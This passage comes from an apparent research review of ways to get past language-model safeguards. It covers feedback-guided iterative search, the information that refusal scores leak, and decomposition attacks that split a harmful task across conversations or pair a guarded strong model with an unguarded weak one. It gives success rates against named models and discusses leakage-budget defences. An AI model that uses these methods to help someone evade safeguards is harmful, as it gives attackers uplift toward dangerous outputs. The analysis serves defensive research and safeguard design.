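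### When extrapolation fails

All these methods work only if the small sample contains some sign of the rare cases. Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not measure probabilities below about one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than their samples. Widely used models receive billions of requests a day, and nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale.

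The forecast also holds only if the kinds of requests stay the same. Jones and colleagues drew their test samples and simulated deployments from the same pool, and they warn that real users may change their requests in response to how the model behaves. Feng and colleagues say their fitted constants hold only for the set of requests and the attack method used to produce them. A new attack method can change every p at once, and a forecast based on the old method would not account for that change.

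The formulas also assume that p stays fixed across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which an attempt uses earlier results, and so does Biroli. In iterative refinement, p may rise as the loop continues, so a forecast based on independent attempts can be far too low.

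## What does feedback add when the loop revises as well as selects?

Repeated sampling starts from the same place on every draw, so a single draw has to succeed on its own. Iterative refinement can keep a partly successful attempt and revise it, so small improvements can add up. Biologists call this cumulative selection. It works only if a nearly right attempt scores higher than a completely wrong one.

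### A hidden string of 20 bits

Suppose someone writes down a secret string of 20 zeros and ones, and a program has to guess it. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible strings. Guessing at random takes about a million tries on average, or about half as many if the program never repeats a guess.

Now suppose that after each guess the program receives a score, which is the number of the 20 bits that are correct. It starts with a random string, which will have about ten correct bits. It then copies the string, flipping each bit with a probability of one in 20, and gets the copy's score. If the copy scores at least as high as the original, the program continues from the copy. Otherwise it makes another copy of the original.

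If i bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is i × (1/20) × (19/20)^19, or about i/53. Roughly one copy in five therefore makes progress when ten bits are wrong, but only one in 53 does when a single bit is wrong. The expected waits, 53/10 + 53/9 + … + 53/1, add up to about 155 tries. For a string of n bits, the largest term in the exact answer is e·n·ln n, where e is about 2.718, which gives 163 for n = 20. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) derives a fuller formula that gives about 130. This is lower than 155 partly because some copies correct two bits at once.

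The gain disappears if the score shows only whether the whole string is right. Every wrong string then has the same score, so the program accepts every wrong copy and wanders at random. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey of such puzzles, gives a proof that no strategy can beat an average of (2^n + 1)/2 tries, the average for guessing without repeats.

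Scores can also lie between these extremes. The averages below follow from that proof and from formulas that Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018) collect in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*.

| What the program learns after each guess | How it searches | Average tries for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Guesses at random without repeats | about 524,000 |
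| Number of correct bits before the first wrong one | Keeps changed copies that score at least as high | about 340 |
| Number of correct bits | Keeps changed copies that score at least as high | about 130 |
| Number of correct bits | The same, but flips exactly one bit per copy | about 58 |

Even a crude score greatly reduces the number of tries needed. Suppose the score shows only how many of the string's four five-bit blocks are completely correct. The program can try all 32 versions of one block while leaving the others unchanged, keep the version with the highest score, and move to the next block. This takes at most 128 tries.

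The difference comes from how much information each reply gives, measured here in units of one fair coin toss. After a random first guess, the count of correct bits gives about 3.2 units on average. A reply of "right" or "wrong" to the same guess gives about 0.00002 units on average, because it is almost certain to be "wrong".

Revising guesses is a convenient way to use the information in the count, but a program that can do enough calculation after its guesses are scored does not have to revise them. In 1963, Erdős and Rényi showed that a fairly short list of random strings, all chosen in advance, will very probably have counts that together identify the secret string. For a secret string of length n, the number of guesses grows as n/log n, which is slower than n.

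The puzzle is also unusually easy to search, because each correct bit raises the score whatever the other bits are. In many real problems, a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on an attempt that no small change improves, even though a much better answer exists. But a language model can read the current attempt and propose a sensible change instead of flipping bits blindly, so results from the puzzle don't carry over to it directly and could overstate or understate how much feedback helps.

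### Search for better programs

The best-known loops of this kind search for computer programs, since a computer can run and score each program automatically. Google DeepMind introduced an early example, FunSearch, in 2023. It showed a small language model high-scoring versions of a single function, usually 10 to 20 lines long, and had the model write new ones. It then scored each new version by running it on a mathematical or scheduling problem. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, but it needed millions of samples.

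*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that needs only thousands of model samples and can rewrite whole files of code. Two Gemini models, one fast and one more capable, propose specific edits to a current program. Each request also shows them several earlier programs and their scores. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the new program with evaluation code that the user supplies. The better programs go into a database from which later requests draw. A later study using the system, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), compares this process to natural selection, with the model supplying the variation and the user's evaluator determining which programs survive.

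AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of this type, from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. One scheduling rule it found recovers idle computing capacity in Google's data centres, on average 0.7% of their total capacity.

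The matrix result involved 15 successive changes to the starting program, including changes to how it measured error and how it added random noise. Plain sampling would have had to produce them all in one answer. To test whether building on earlier changes helped, Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time. For the same amount of computation, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, one about matrices and one about packing spheres. Results on the matrix problem were also worse when they used only a small model, so the model matters as well as the loop.

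The same method works on the instructions that a model receives. AlphaEvolve keeps a second database of instructions that the models suggested and improves them alongside the programs. Turning this off made the matrix results worse. GEPA, a system that evolves prompts, also uses written feedback. A model reviews earlier attempts and describes what went right or wrong, and these lessons guide the next revision. An explanation of why an attempt failed can contain far more information than the attempt's score.

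### When plain sampling does as well

Several studies from 2026 compared these systems with much simpler ones and found that the advantage depended heavily on the problem. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with plain random sampling on nine mathematical problems. It also tested an intermediate method that showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

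Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the intermediate method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, so luck could have changed some of these results. But if revision always helped as much as it does in the bit puzzle, ShinkaEvolve, with its dozens of adjustable settings, should have won more clearly.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a loop almost as simple as the one in the puzzle. It asks a model for many edits to the best program so far, keeps the best edit if it scores at least as high, and repeats. With equal numbers of model answers, it beat repeated sampling on two problems and showed no significant difference on a third. The gap on one of the two was small. All three problems also appear in Gideoni and colleagues' study, with these results:

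| Problem | Better result | Plain sampling | Random earlier programs shown | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, about how much two functions must overlap | Lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 |
| Find a set of whole numbers with many differences but few sums | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |

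The two studies mostly agree when each problem is considered separately. Feedback helped with the circles in both. On the overlap problem, revision had a slight advantage in both studies. On the number sets, plain sampling was the best of the three methods in Gideoni and colleagues' test, and revision gave no clear benefit in the other study.

The number sets also show how revision can hold a search back. Beck and colleagues noticed that their starting program looked only at whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain far larger ones. Editing that program kept the search in that range, and every method stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A separate run dropped the starting program, used a different model and included a hint about large numbers. It reached 99%, but because all three things changed at once, it is unclear which was responsible.

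Gideoni and colleagues found that reformulating a problem had a larger effect. On a problem about bounds in Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The human experts' reformulation improved the value by about 20 times as much as the search had.

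Having a chain of revisions may matter more than how long it is. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) divided a budget of 200 programs into one, two, five or ten separate evolutionary runs. On a task where small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer, all four arrangements performed similarly, with the single long run and the ten short runs doing best. Restarting discards accumulated progress, but it also gives the search a chance to escape a poor starting direction.

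### What the revisions change

A high final score does not show how a loop reached it. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded every program in 121 runs of four systems, including GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. Each run spent 100 rounds on either a mathematical problem or a programming contest.

The best program was typically only six generations away from the starting one on the mathematical problems and four on the contests, so most rounds contributed nothing to the final answer. Many unproductive rounds are to be expected, since the program in the bit puzzle makes only about ten improvements in 130 tries. But the systems also did not keep track of what they had tried, and about 30% of the lines of code they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run.

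The most common edits adjusted numbers already in the program, but rarer edits, such as bringing in an outside software library or restructuring the program, were the most likely to raise the score. Some gains were also specific to the scorer. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's score rose on the public tests but fell by 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones, while another system gained 1,606 on the same hidden tests.

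### Archives of varied failures

Developers use the same kind of loop to find failures in their own models, a practice called red-teaming. One program writes test requests, the model under test answers them, and an automated judge scores how bad each answer is. The requests that produce the worst answers become the starting point for new requests. Developers can then repair the model before release or add the failures to its training data.

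A search for the single worst case tends to find one weakness and then produce many slight variations of it, so a developer who fixes that weakness may learn nothing about the others. Quality-diversity search instead keeps an archive with separate places for different kinds of failure. A team testing translation software, for example, could sort sentences by language and length and keep the worst mistranslation for each combination. A bad mistake in a short Finnish sentence would then stay in the archive even if long German sentences produced worse ones.

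Using feedback to revise outputs as well as select them can widen the range of failures found. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, sorted failures by type of harm and style of request. They report that their method covered 27.6% more of these combinations than earlier methods and raised a combined measure of quality and variety by 26.0%.

Variety can also help the search find worse failures. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, grouped similar tests and let each group develop separately. The grouped search covered more topics, and its most toxic answer scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for an ungrouped search. Toxicity scores differed only at the extreme, as the top 5% of answers scored above about 0.30 in both searches. The experiment had five runs of each search and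 relied on one automated scorer, so it is weak evidence about other models or scorers.

A larger follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), was less encouraging. It ran each version of the search ten times, with 2,000 tests per run. In every version, the highest-scoring tests became more alike as the search went on, and having more groups did not reliably keep them varied. Their variety depended a lot on how the program measured similarity. With one measure, the strong tests stayed spread over many of the original topics, while with another the search reached equally high scores but concentrated on variations of a few topics.

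Coverage figures therefore need the same caution as success rates. A developer who finds failures in 90% of the archive's categories may still miss a serious weakness that falls outside all of them. An empty category may mean that the model has no failures of that kind, or only that the search didn't find any.

Fixed tests have a similar weakness when developers use them to assess a safeguard. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses and defeated all of them with attacks adapted to each one, although the original publications had reported almost no failures for most of them.

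### What refusals and scores give away

A safeguard's replies are also feedback. If every blocked request receives the same refusal, the user learns only that the request failed, like the program in the bit puzzle that receives only "wrong" as a reply. If the reply includes the filter's numerical risk score, the user gets something closer to the count of correct bits. Explanations that change with the severity of the request may have a similar effect. A provider can reveal less by keeping classifier scores private and using a uniform refusal.

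Rounding the score is a weaker protection. In the four-block version of the puzzle, the score could take only five values instead of 21, and the program still needed at most 128 tries. Making someone send every request before seeing any reply does not solve the problem either. The scores of guesses chosen in advance can be enough to identify the string, so a protection has to reduce the amount of information in the replies.

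A uniform refusal still reveals something. A yes-or-no reply carries the most information when both answers are equally likely: one bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If one request in 100 gets through, the average reply carries about 0.08 bits. The puzzle's right-or-wrong score is an extreme case because success is very rare. A filter that decides borderline requests inconsistently reveals more than one that refuses them all, although refusing them all would also block more harmless users.

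The provider controls only part of the feedback. In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies the evaluator, and the models that write the programs do not need to supply a score. Anyone who can judge a model's answers can use them to write the next request, even if every refusal is identical. Hiding the filter's scores makes it harder to search for a request that the filter will pass, but it does much less to stop someone from gradually improving permitted answers.

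The case for hiding scores would be weak if feedback made little difference to searches against real safeguards. This is a serious possibility, since plain sampling sometimes did as well as revision on mathematical problems. A developer could check by running the same search, with the same number of attempts, against two copies of a safeguard, one returning its risk score and the other only a uniform refusal. If the attack success rates were about equal, the search was probably relying on the user's own scorer or on chance, and hiding the score would protect very little. A much lower rate against the copy with uniform refusals would support keeping scores private, but only for the kinds of search the developer tested.

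## How can answers that are each harmless add up to a harmful result?

In decomposition, the attacker assembles a harmful result from permitted answers, so the model never has to produce a forbidden one. Repeated sampling and iterative refinement defeat a safeguard only if the model produces a forbidden answer at least once.

Suppose a newspaper's chatbot must not reveal the solution to today's crossword but will answer general-knowledge questions. A reader can turn each clue into a question and write the replies into the grid. No single reply is the solution, and without the grid the replies are only a list of unrelated words. The reader also has to notice when a reply doesn't fit the crossing letters.

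In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described this threat to language models as "mosaic prompts". They treat a filter as a function that reads one piece of text. It passes on any text in a permitted set and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. The attacker wants a text outside the permitted set, knows how its parts fit together, and obtains each part as a permitted text in a separate conversation. The filter never receives the assembled text, so it can't block it.

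The attacker has to know the structure, which is difficult, although Glukhov and colleagues note that an attacker may sometimes be able to learn it from the model. They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem. Security engineers often cannot solve a problem completely, so they limit the damage with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

### A strong model that refuses and a weak one that doesn't

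Every question in the crossword example is innocent, but many harmful tasks include at least one plainly harmful part, which a well-guarded model will refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) pointed out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (later presented at the ICML machine-learning conference) that this part is often easy. An attacker can therefore give the hard but harmless work to a strong, guarded model and the easy but harmful work to a weak model that rarely refuses. Together, the models may complete a task that the strong one would refuse and the weak one couldn't do alone.

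Formally, the attack is an outer selection loop with several models. The attacker has a set of models and a test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o is the harmful result and 0 otherwise. At each turn, the attacker looks at all the earlier requests and outputs, then chooses a model and a new request. The attacker wins if some output passes the test within N turns. Developers normally test the case with only one model before release. A larger set helps the attacker only if the models have different strengths.

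An attacker who could produce the harmful result unaided would gain nothing from combining harmless answers. Jones and colleagues therefore limit the threat to attackers who want to automate the work or need something that no human could produce alone.

They tested four kinds of output: program code with a deliberate security flaw, hacking scripts, explicit images, and messages meant to manipulate simulated social media users. For each, they compared the pair of models with two controls. In one, a single model received the whole task. In the other, a single model received every part of the divided task, to test whether dividing the task was enough without a second model.

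The table gives the success rates on 300 tasks involving flawed code. The strong model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored zero in both controls.

| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, divided task | Paired with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

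Dividing the task barely helped the weak models when they worked alone, and it made two of them worse. The gain came from the strong model. The best pair succeeded on 21.5% of 130 hacking scripts, while its weak member alone succeeded on 10.8%. On three sets of 100 images, pairs succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, while no model working alone exceeded 12%.

The quality of this evidence varies. GPT-4 judged the code, because expert reviews of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Its mistakes could shift every number in the table, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%. The authors judged the images themselves, without knowing how each one had been made. The manipulation experiment provides the weakest evidence, since GPT-4 played the people whose opinions the messages were supposed to change.

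Jones and colleagues did not try hard to break the strong models' safeguards directly, and they acknowledge that a good jailbreak might have done better on some tasks. They argue that the pair would work even if nobody could jailbreak the strong model, because the strong model never has to do anything its developer trained it to refuse.

### Fifty questions for measuring uplift

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much decomposition helps an attacker on tasks that require a strong model. Existing test questions were unsuitable because many were too easy, and two safety-trained Claude models answered more than 99.9% of one leading set of misuse-related questions without refusing. The team therefore built a new dataset, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, whose questions had to meet three conditions.

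Weak models must find the question hard, or the attacker wouldn't need a strong one. Safety-trained models must refuse it, or the attacker could just ask them. Strong models without safeguards must be able to answer it, because otherwise an attack might fail only because no model knew the answer.

Uplift is Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T), where r_attack is the attacker's success rate on the tasks T with the strong model's help and r_weak is the weak model's success rate alone. The questions need to be hard so that r_weak is low, and answerable so that r_attack can be high. The safety-trained model also needs to refuse them, so that a high r_attack means the attacker got past a safeguard.

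Few questions met all three conditions. GPT-4.1 generated 4,800 candidates. Three strong models gave the same answer to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained models refused 1,227 of those. Removing the questions that weak models could answer left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. The biology questions seem to measure ability. Across ten models, scores on them correlated at 0.94 with a general measure of biological reasoning, compared with 0.11 for the older questions that GPT-4.1 had worked from.

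The team then compared direct questions, four jailbreak methods and two versions of decomposition. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per task. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, combined the answers in the decomposition attacks.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% and 50.6% |
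| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% and 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% and 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% and 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% and 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% and 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% and 81.2% |

Decomposition had its clearest advantage on GPT-5, where one jailbreak method made no difference and the other three reached only 13% to 19%. On four of the other six models, a jailbreak matched or beat decomposition. Brown and colleagues conclude that decomposition is most effective against the safest models, but this conclusion depends heavily on the GPT-5 result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused direct requests nearly as consistently as GPT-5, yet the best jailbreak and the better version of decomposition were practically tied on it.

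GPT-5 also refused many of the parts as harmful and answered only 48.3% of them, so the weak model often had to work with an incomplete set of answers.

The rise from 1.3% to about 50% overstates GPT-5's contribution. The questions are multiple-choice and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Measured from 25%, the uplift is about 20 to 26 percentage points instead of 44 to 49. The formula makes roughly this correction, since the weak model alone did little better than guessing.

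Guessing also affects the comparison with jailbreaks. A decomposition attack ends with the weak model choosing an option, so lucky guesses count toward its score, while a refused jailbreak scores nothing. If all of the best jailbreak's failures on GPT-5 were refusals and the attacker guessed on those questions, the jailbreak's score would rise from 19% to about 39%, which is still below decomposition's score but much closer to it.

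### Where the gain comes from

Dividing a problem into parts can help a model reason even when nothing is forbidden. If this explained the results, they would be weak evidence about safeguards. To check, Brown and colleagues used decomposition on questions that the strong model, GPT-4.1, answers without refusing, and accuracy was lower than when they asked the model directly.

Decomposition makes answers less accurate, likely because the strong model receives each part without its context and a less capable model then has to combine the answers. An attacker therefore has reason to use it only when the strong model refuses the direct question. In that case, any help from the strong model outweighs the lost accuracy. This is consistent with the single-model controls in the study by Jones and colleagues, where dividing the task without a strong model's help achieved little.

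The control is not conclusive because it used the older, easier questions, and decomposition might still improve reasoning on harder ones. But o3-mini, which answered 78% of the new questions correctly when asked directly, gained only about four points from decomposition. We would expect a small gain like this if the method mainly gets around refusals.

The control also suggests that refusals still limited the results. If decomposition gives worse answers than directly asking a model that doesn't refuse, GPT-5 would probably have scored higher than 50% without safeguards.

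### The same parts in one message or in many conversations

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) kept the parts of each task the same and changed only how they delivered them. They sent all the parts in a single message, sent them one at a time in the same conversation, or sent each part to a new session that saw only that part and any earlier result it needed. They ran every combination of nine models, two harmful scenarios and three delivery methods 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

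The average success rate was 18.7% with a single message, 26% over several turns and 37.4% over separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures at each step. Isak and Dressman suggest that a model can recognise the purpose more easily when it sees the whole plan at once. The increase of about 11 points from several turns to separate sessions is the best available estimate of what a provider loses by judging each conversation alone, because the model received the parts one at a time in both cases.

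The average rate across all nine models rose by 18.7 points between the first arrangement and the last, but two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise. If those two models' rates did not change at all, the other seven rose by about 24 points on average (18.7 × 9/7). The average of 37.4% is therefore a poor guide to any particular model.

A run counted as a success if an AI judge found at least half of the items on a checklist for the finished result, so some successes were incomplete. This threshold makes sense for a study of gradual accumulation, because half a result is worth more to an attacker than none. The attack success rates don't subtract what an attacker could do without the models. An expert divided the task into parts beforehand, so the experiment gave the attacker the structure that Glukhov's argument requires.

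### Do the results hold on larger tests?

Two scenarios and fifty questions are a small basis for general claims. If the fifty questions are a random sample of similar ones, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The published margins of two or three points are too narrow to include this uncertainty. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because all the methods were tested on the same questions, but differences of one or two points are not meaningful.

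A larger test gave similar results. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents working in a simulated company with databases, file storage and chat. The researchers gave seven agents each task whole and then in parts, clearing the conversation between parts. Six of the agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the divided ones. Dividing the tasks raised their success rates from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh agent, a small open-weight model that seldom refused anything, had its success rate rise from 16% to 32%.

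An agent succeeded at a task only by meeting every checkpoint, not by answering multiple-choice questions. Three-quarters of the checkpoints were fixed rules that tested the state of the simulated company, such as whether a file had moved. When divided tasks failed, it was usually because the agent lacked skill. Refusals caused 3% to 32% of the failures, depending on the agent.

Three safety classifiers that read each part in isolation labelled about 97% of the parts benign, and human reviewers mostly agreed. Tasks had six parts on average, so a classifier that flagged 3% of parts at random would flag at least one part in about 17% of tasks. Looking at all the flags for a task together would give a provider only slightly more information.

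DecompBench uses tasks built to be divided into harmless parts, so its results show what happens when such a division exists, but not how many real harmful tasks have one. Almost half the tasks also involve financial crime or tampering with audit records, where the individual actions resemble ordinary office work.

### How good does the weak model have to be?

A weak model may be unable to use the help it gets. In the flawed-code test, Llama 2 13B succeeded only 4% of the time when paired with Claude 3 Opus, while Llama 2 70B reached 43% with the same partner. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, since Mistral 7B, which is smaller than both, did best of all. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the benefit of consulting a stronger model depended on the weaker model's skill.

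However, a more capable weak model does not always gain more. Mixtral had the highest score of the five models working alone, 25.3%, and gained only six points from Claude 3 Opus. There is no uplift for a model that cannot use the answers or for one that could have completed the task unaided. Better open-weight models can therefore make attackers more dangerous while reducing how much of the danger comes from a guarded model.

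The choice of weak model also affects the measured uplift. In DecompBench, Kothamasu and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed as the baseline. It never refused and never completed a task, so r_weak was zero and the whole success rate of the divided attacks counts as uplift. But GPT-4o, a far more capable model, divided the tasks. An attacker who had only the small Llama model might divide them badly and achieve much less, while one who had a strong open-weight model without refusals might not need to divide them at all. One of the six agents that usually refused whole tasks was based on GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model, and a version of it without refusals would have been a more demanding baseline.

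### From correct answers to harm

Someone carrying out a real task doesn't have the list of possible answers that a multiple-choice question gives the attacker, and also has to work out what to ask and recognise wrong answers. The answer key for the fifty biology questions is uncertain too, because it consists of answers that three strong models agreed on. If all three gave the same wrong answer, an attack that reproduces it counts as a success.

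Correct answers may also fail to produce practical results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked on a series of biology tasks for eight weeks in 2025. About half the participants had ordinary internet access, and the rest also had leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

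The providers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so participants had easier access to the models than someone using decomposition would. This makes the result more relevant here, because decomposition can recover at most the information a model already has, and usually recovers less. But the trial had only nine completions in total, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

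The effect was much larger on tasks done entirely at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards, and where that is true, an attacker has no reason to divide the task.

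The laboratory result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported on transcripts from the trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Accuracy matters especially when a task combines many answers, because one error can spoil the result. If a task needs ten independent answers and each is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only about 35% of the time. At 99% accuracy, that rises to about 90%.

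## Can any filter on single answers prevent this?

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can fail against decomposition. Suppose a game-show host hides a prize behind the left or right door, then tosses a coin. A chatbot must not reveal the door, but in separate conversations it will say how the coin landed and whether the coin matches the door (heads matches left, tails matches right). Together the two answers reveal the door, but either one alone leaves a 50% chance that the prize is behind each door, so a filter that reads only one answer has no reason to block it.

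Glukhov and colleagues distinguish forcing a forbidden output from inferring forbidden knowledge, and success also means something different in each case. Anyone who knows which outputs are forbidden can check for one by reading the answer. An attacker who infers, whom they call an "inferential adversary", succeeds by becoming confident in a forbidden conclusion. That depends on what the adversary already knew, which does not appear in the answer. For example, telling a contestant whether the coin matches the door reveals where the prize is only if the contestant saw the toss.

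### Measuring what the attacker learns

Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the exchange:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

If an attacker's belief in the correct answer rises from 0.25, a pure guess among four options, to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 nats. The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although the second leaves the attacker knowing almost nothing. Multiplying by the final belief gives 1.98 nats for the first and 0.02 for the second. Growing confidence in a wrong answer does not count as leakage.

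The measure gives a lot of weight to attackers who start out confidently wrong. If an attacker's belief in the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the score is about 4.05 nats, three and a half times the score for a rise from 0.25 to 0.9. A few questions like this can dominate an average.

Glukhov and colleagues tested two attack methods, decomposition and direct refinement, on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Direct refinement means rewriting a request for the forbidden answer itself. They selected questions that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, then used the same classifier to filter requests to a large guarded model and the model's answers. They recorded the probabilities that a small attacking model assigned to the options before and after about six exchanges with the guarded model. The table gives average leakage with its standard error, and the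 average number of times the filter flagged something during an attack.

| Method and attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Direct refinement, Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Decomposition, Llama 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
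| Direct refinement, Llama 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

In three of the four comparisons, decomposition leaked more than twice as much as direct refinement, and the difference was statistically significant. The exception was Mistral on chemistry, where the p-value was 0.317. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

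Decomposition also raised fewer flags in every comparison. An average of 0.03 flags per attack means at least 97% of those attacks raised none. The design favoured decomposition somewhat, because the filter had already flagged all of these questions in their direct form.

The published version of the paper has a larger experiment, with 744 questions, four guarded models and three attacking models. Glukhov and colleagues again found more leakage from decomposition. They had further trained one guarded model to remove hazardous knowledge, which cut its own accuracy on the full question set from 66% to 37.5%. Decomposition worked about as well against it as before, perhaps because the training left the harmless background facts intact. The method failed on many questions, including some that asked for a single fact and so could not be split into useful parts.

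### A budget for leakage

A provider could try to limit the total leakage instead of looking for forbidden outputs. Glukhov and colleagues define a guarantee of this kind. For every attacker in an assumed set, and every choice of k queries, the expected leakage must stay below a fixed limit. Nobody could check this directly, since even 1,000 possible queries give more than 10^41 different sets of 20. They therefore limit each answer to an expected leakage of ε and prove a composition theorem, which bounds the total:

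total leakage ≤ kε + dependence between the answers

The second term measures how much each answer depends on the earlier ones, given the true answer to the forbidden question. If the answers are independent in this sense, the term is zero and the total is at most kε. The proof draws on *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022), which expresses a family of privacy guarantees in terms of information theory.

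Glukhov and colleagues propose keeping each answer's expected leakage within ε through randomized response, adapted from a technique for protecting survey respondents. The system returns the model's answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. A blank leaks nothing, so expected leakage is proportional to t. If an answer can leak at most L, the system can set t to ε/L, or to 1 if L is already below ε.

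Suppose the total budget is 1 nat over 20 queries and the answers are independent, so each answer may leak 0.05 nats on average. If a single answer can leak L = 0.5 nats, the system may answer only 10% of the time, and an attacker who sends 20 queries receives two real answers on average. Allowing 200 queries would not help honest users, because the answer rate would drop to 1% and they would still receive two on average. The expected number of real answers is always the budget divided by L.

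The limit applies to the average attacker. In this example, about 13% of attackers would receive four or more real answers, which could leak 2 nats or more.

If blanks are useless to honest users, the system keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness wherever it applies the rule. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every mechanism meeting the single-answer bound has limited usefulness. Users can learn a lot only if the forbidden knowledge does not already determine what they want to know, or if the answers make attackers more confident in permitted conclusions. This loss of usefulness matters because a toxicologist and a poisoner may need the same fact. A provider could return blanks only on dangerous subjects, but it would have to recognise those subjects from single requests, and the parts of a divided task often look harmless.

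### What the guarantee assumes

The independence assumption excludes the coin and door example. Each answer leaks nothing alone, so kε is zero and the whole leakage of ln 2 (0.69 nats) is in the dependence term. Randomized response would never blank either answer, because it sets the answer rate from what one answer can leak alone. The theorem still holds, but a budget for single answers gives no protection here.

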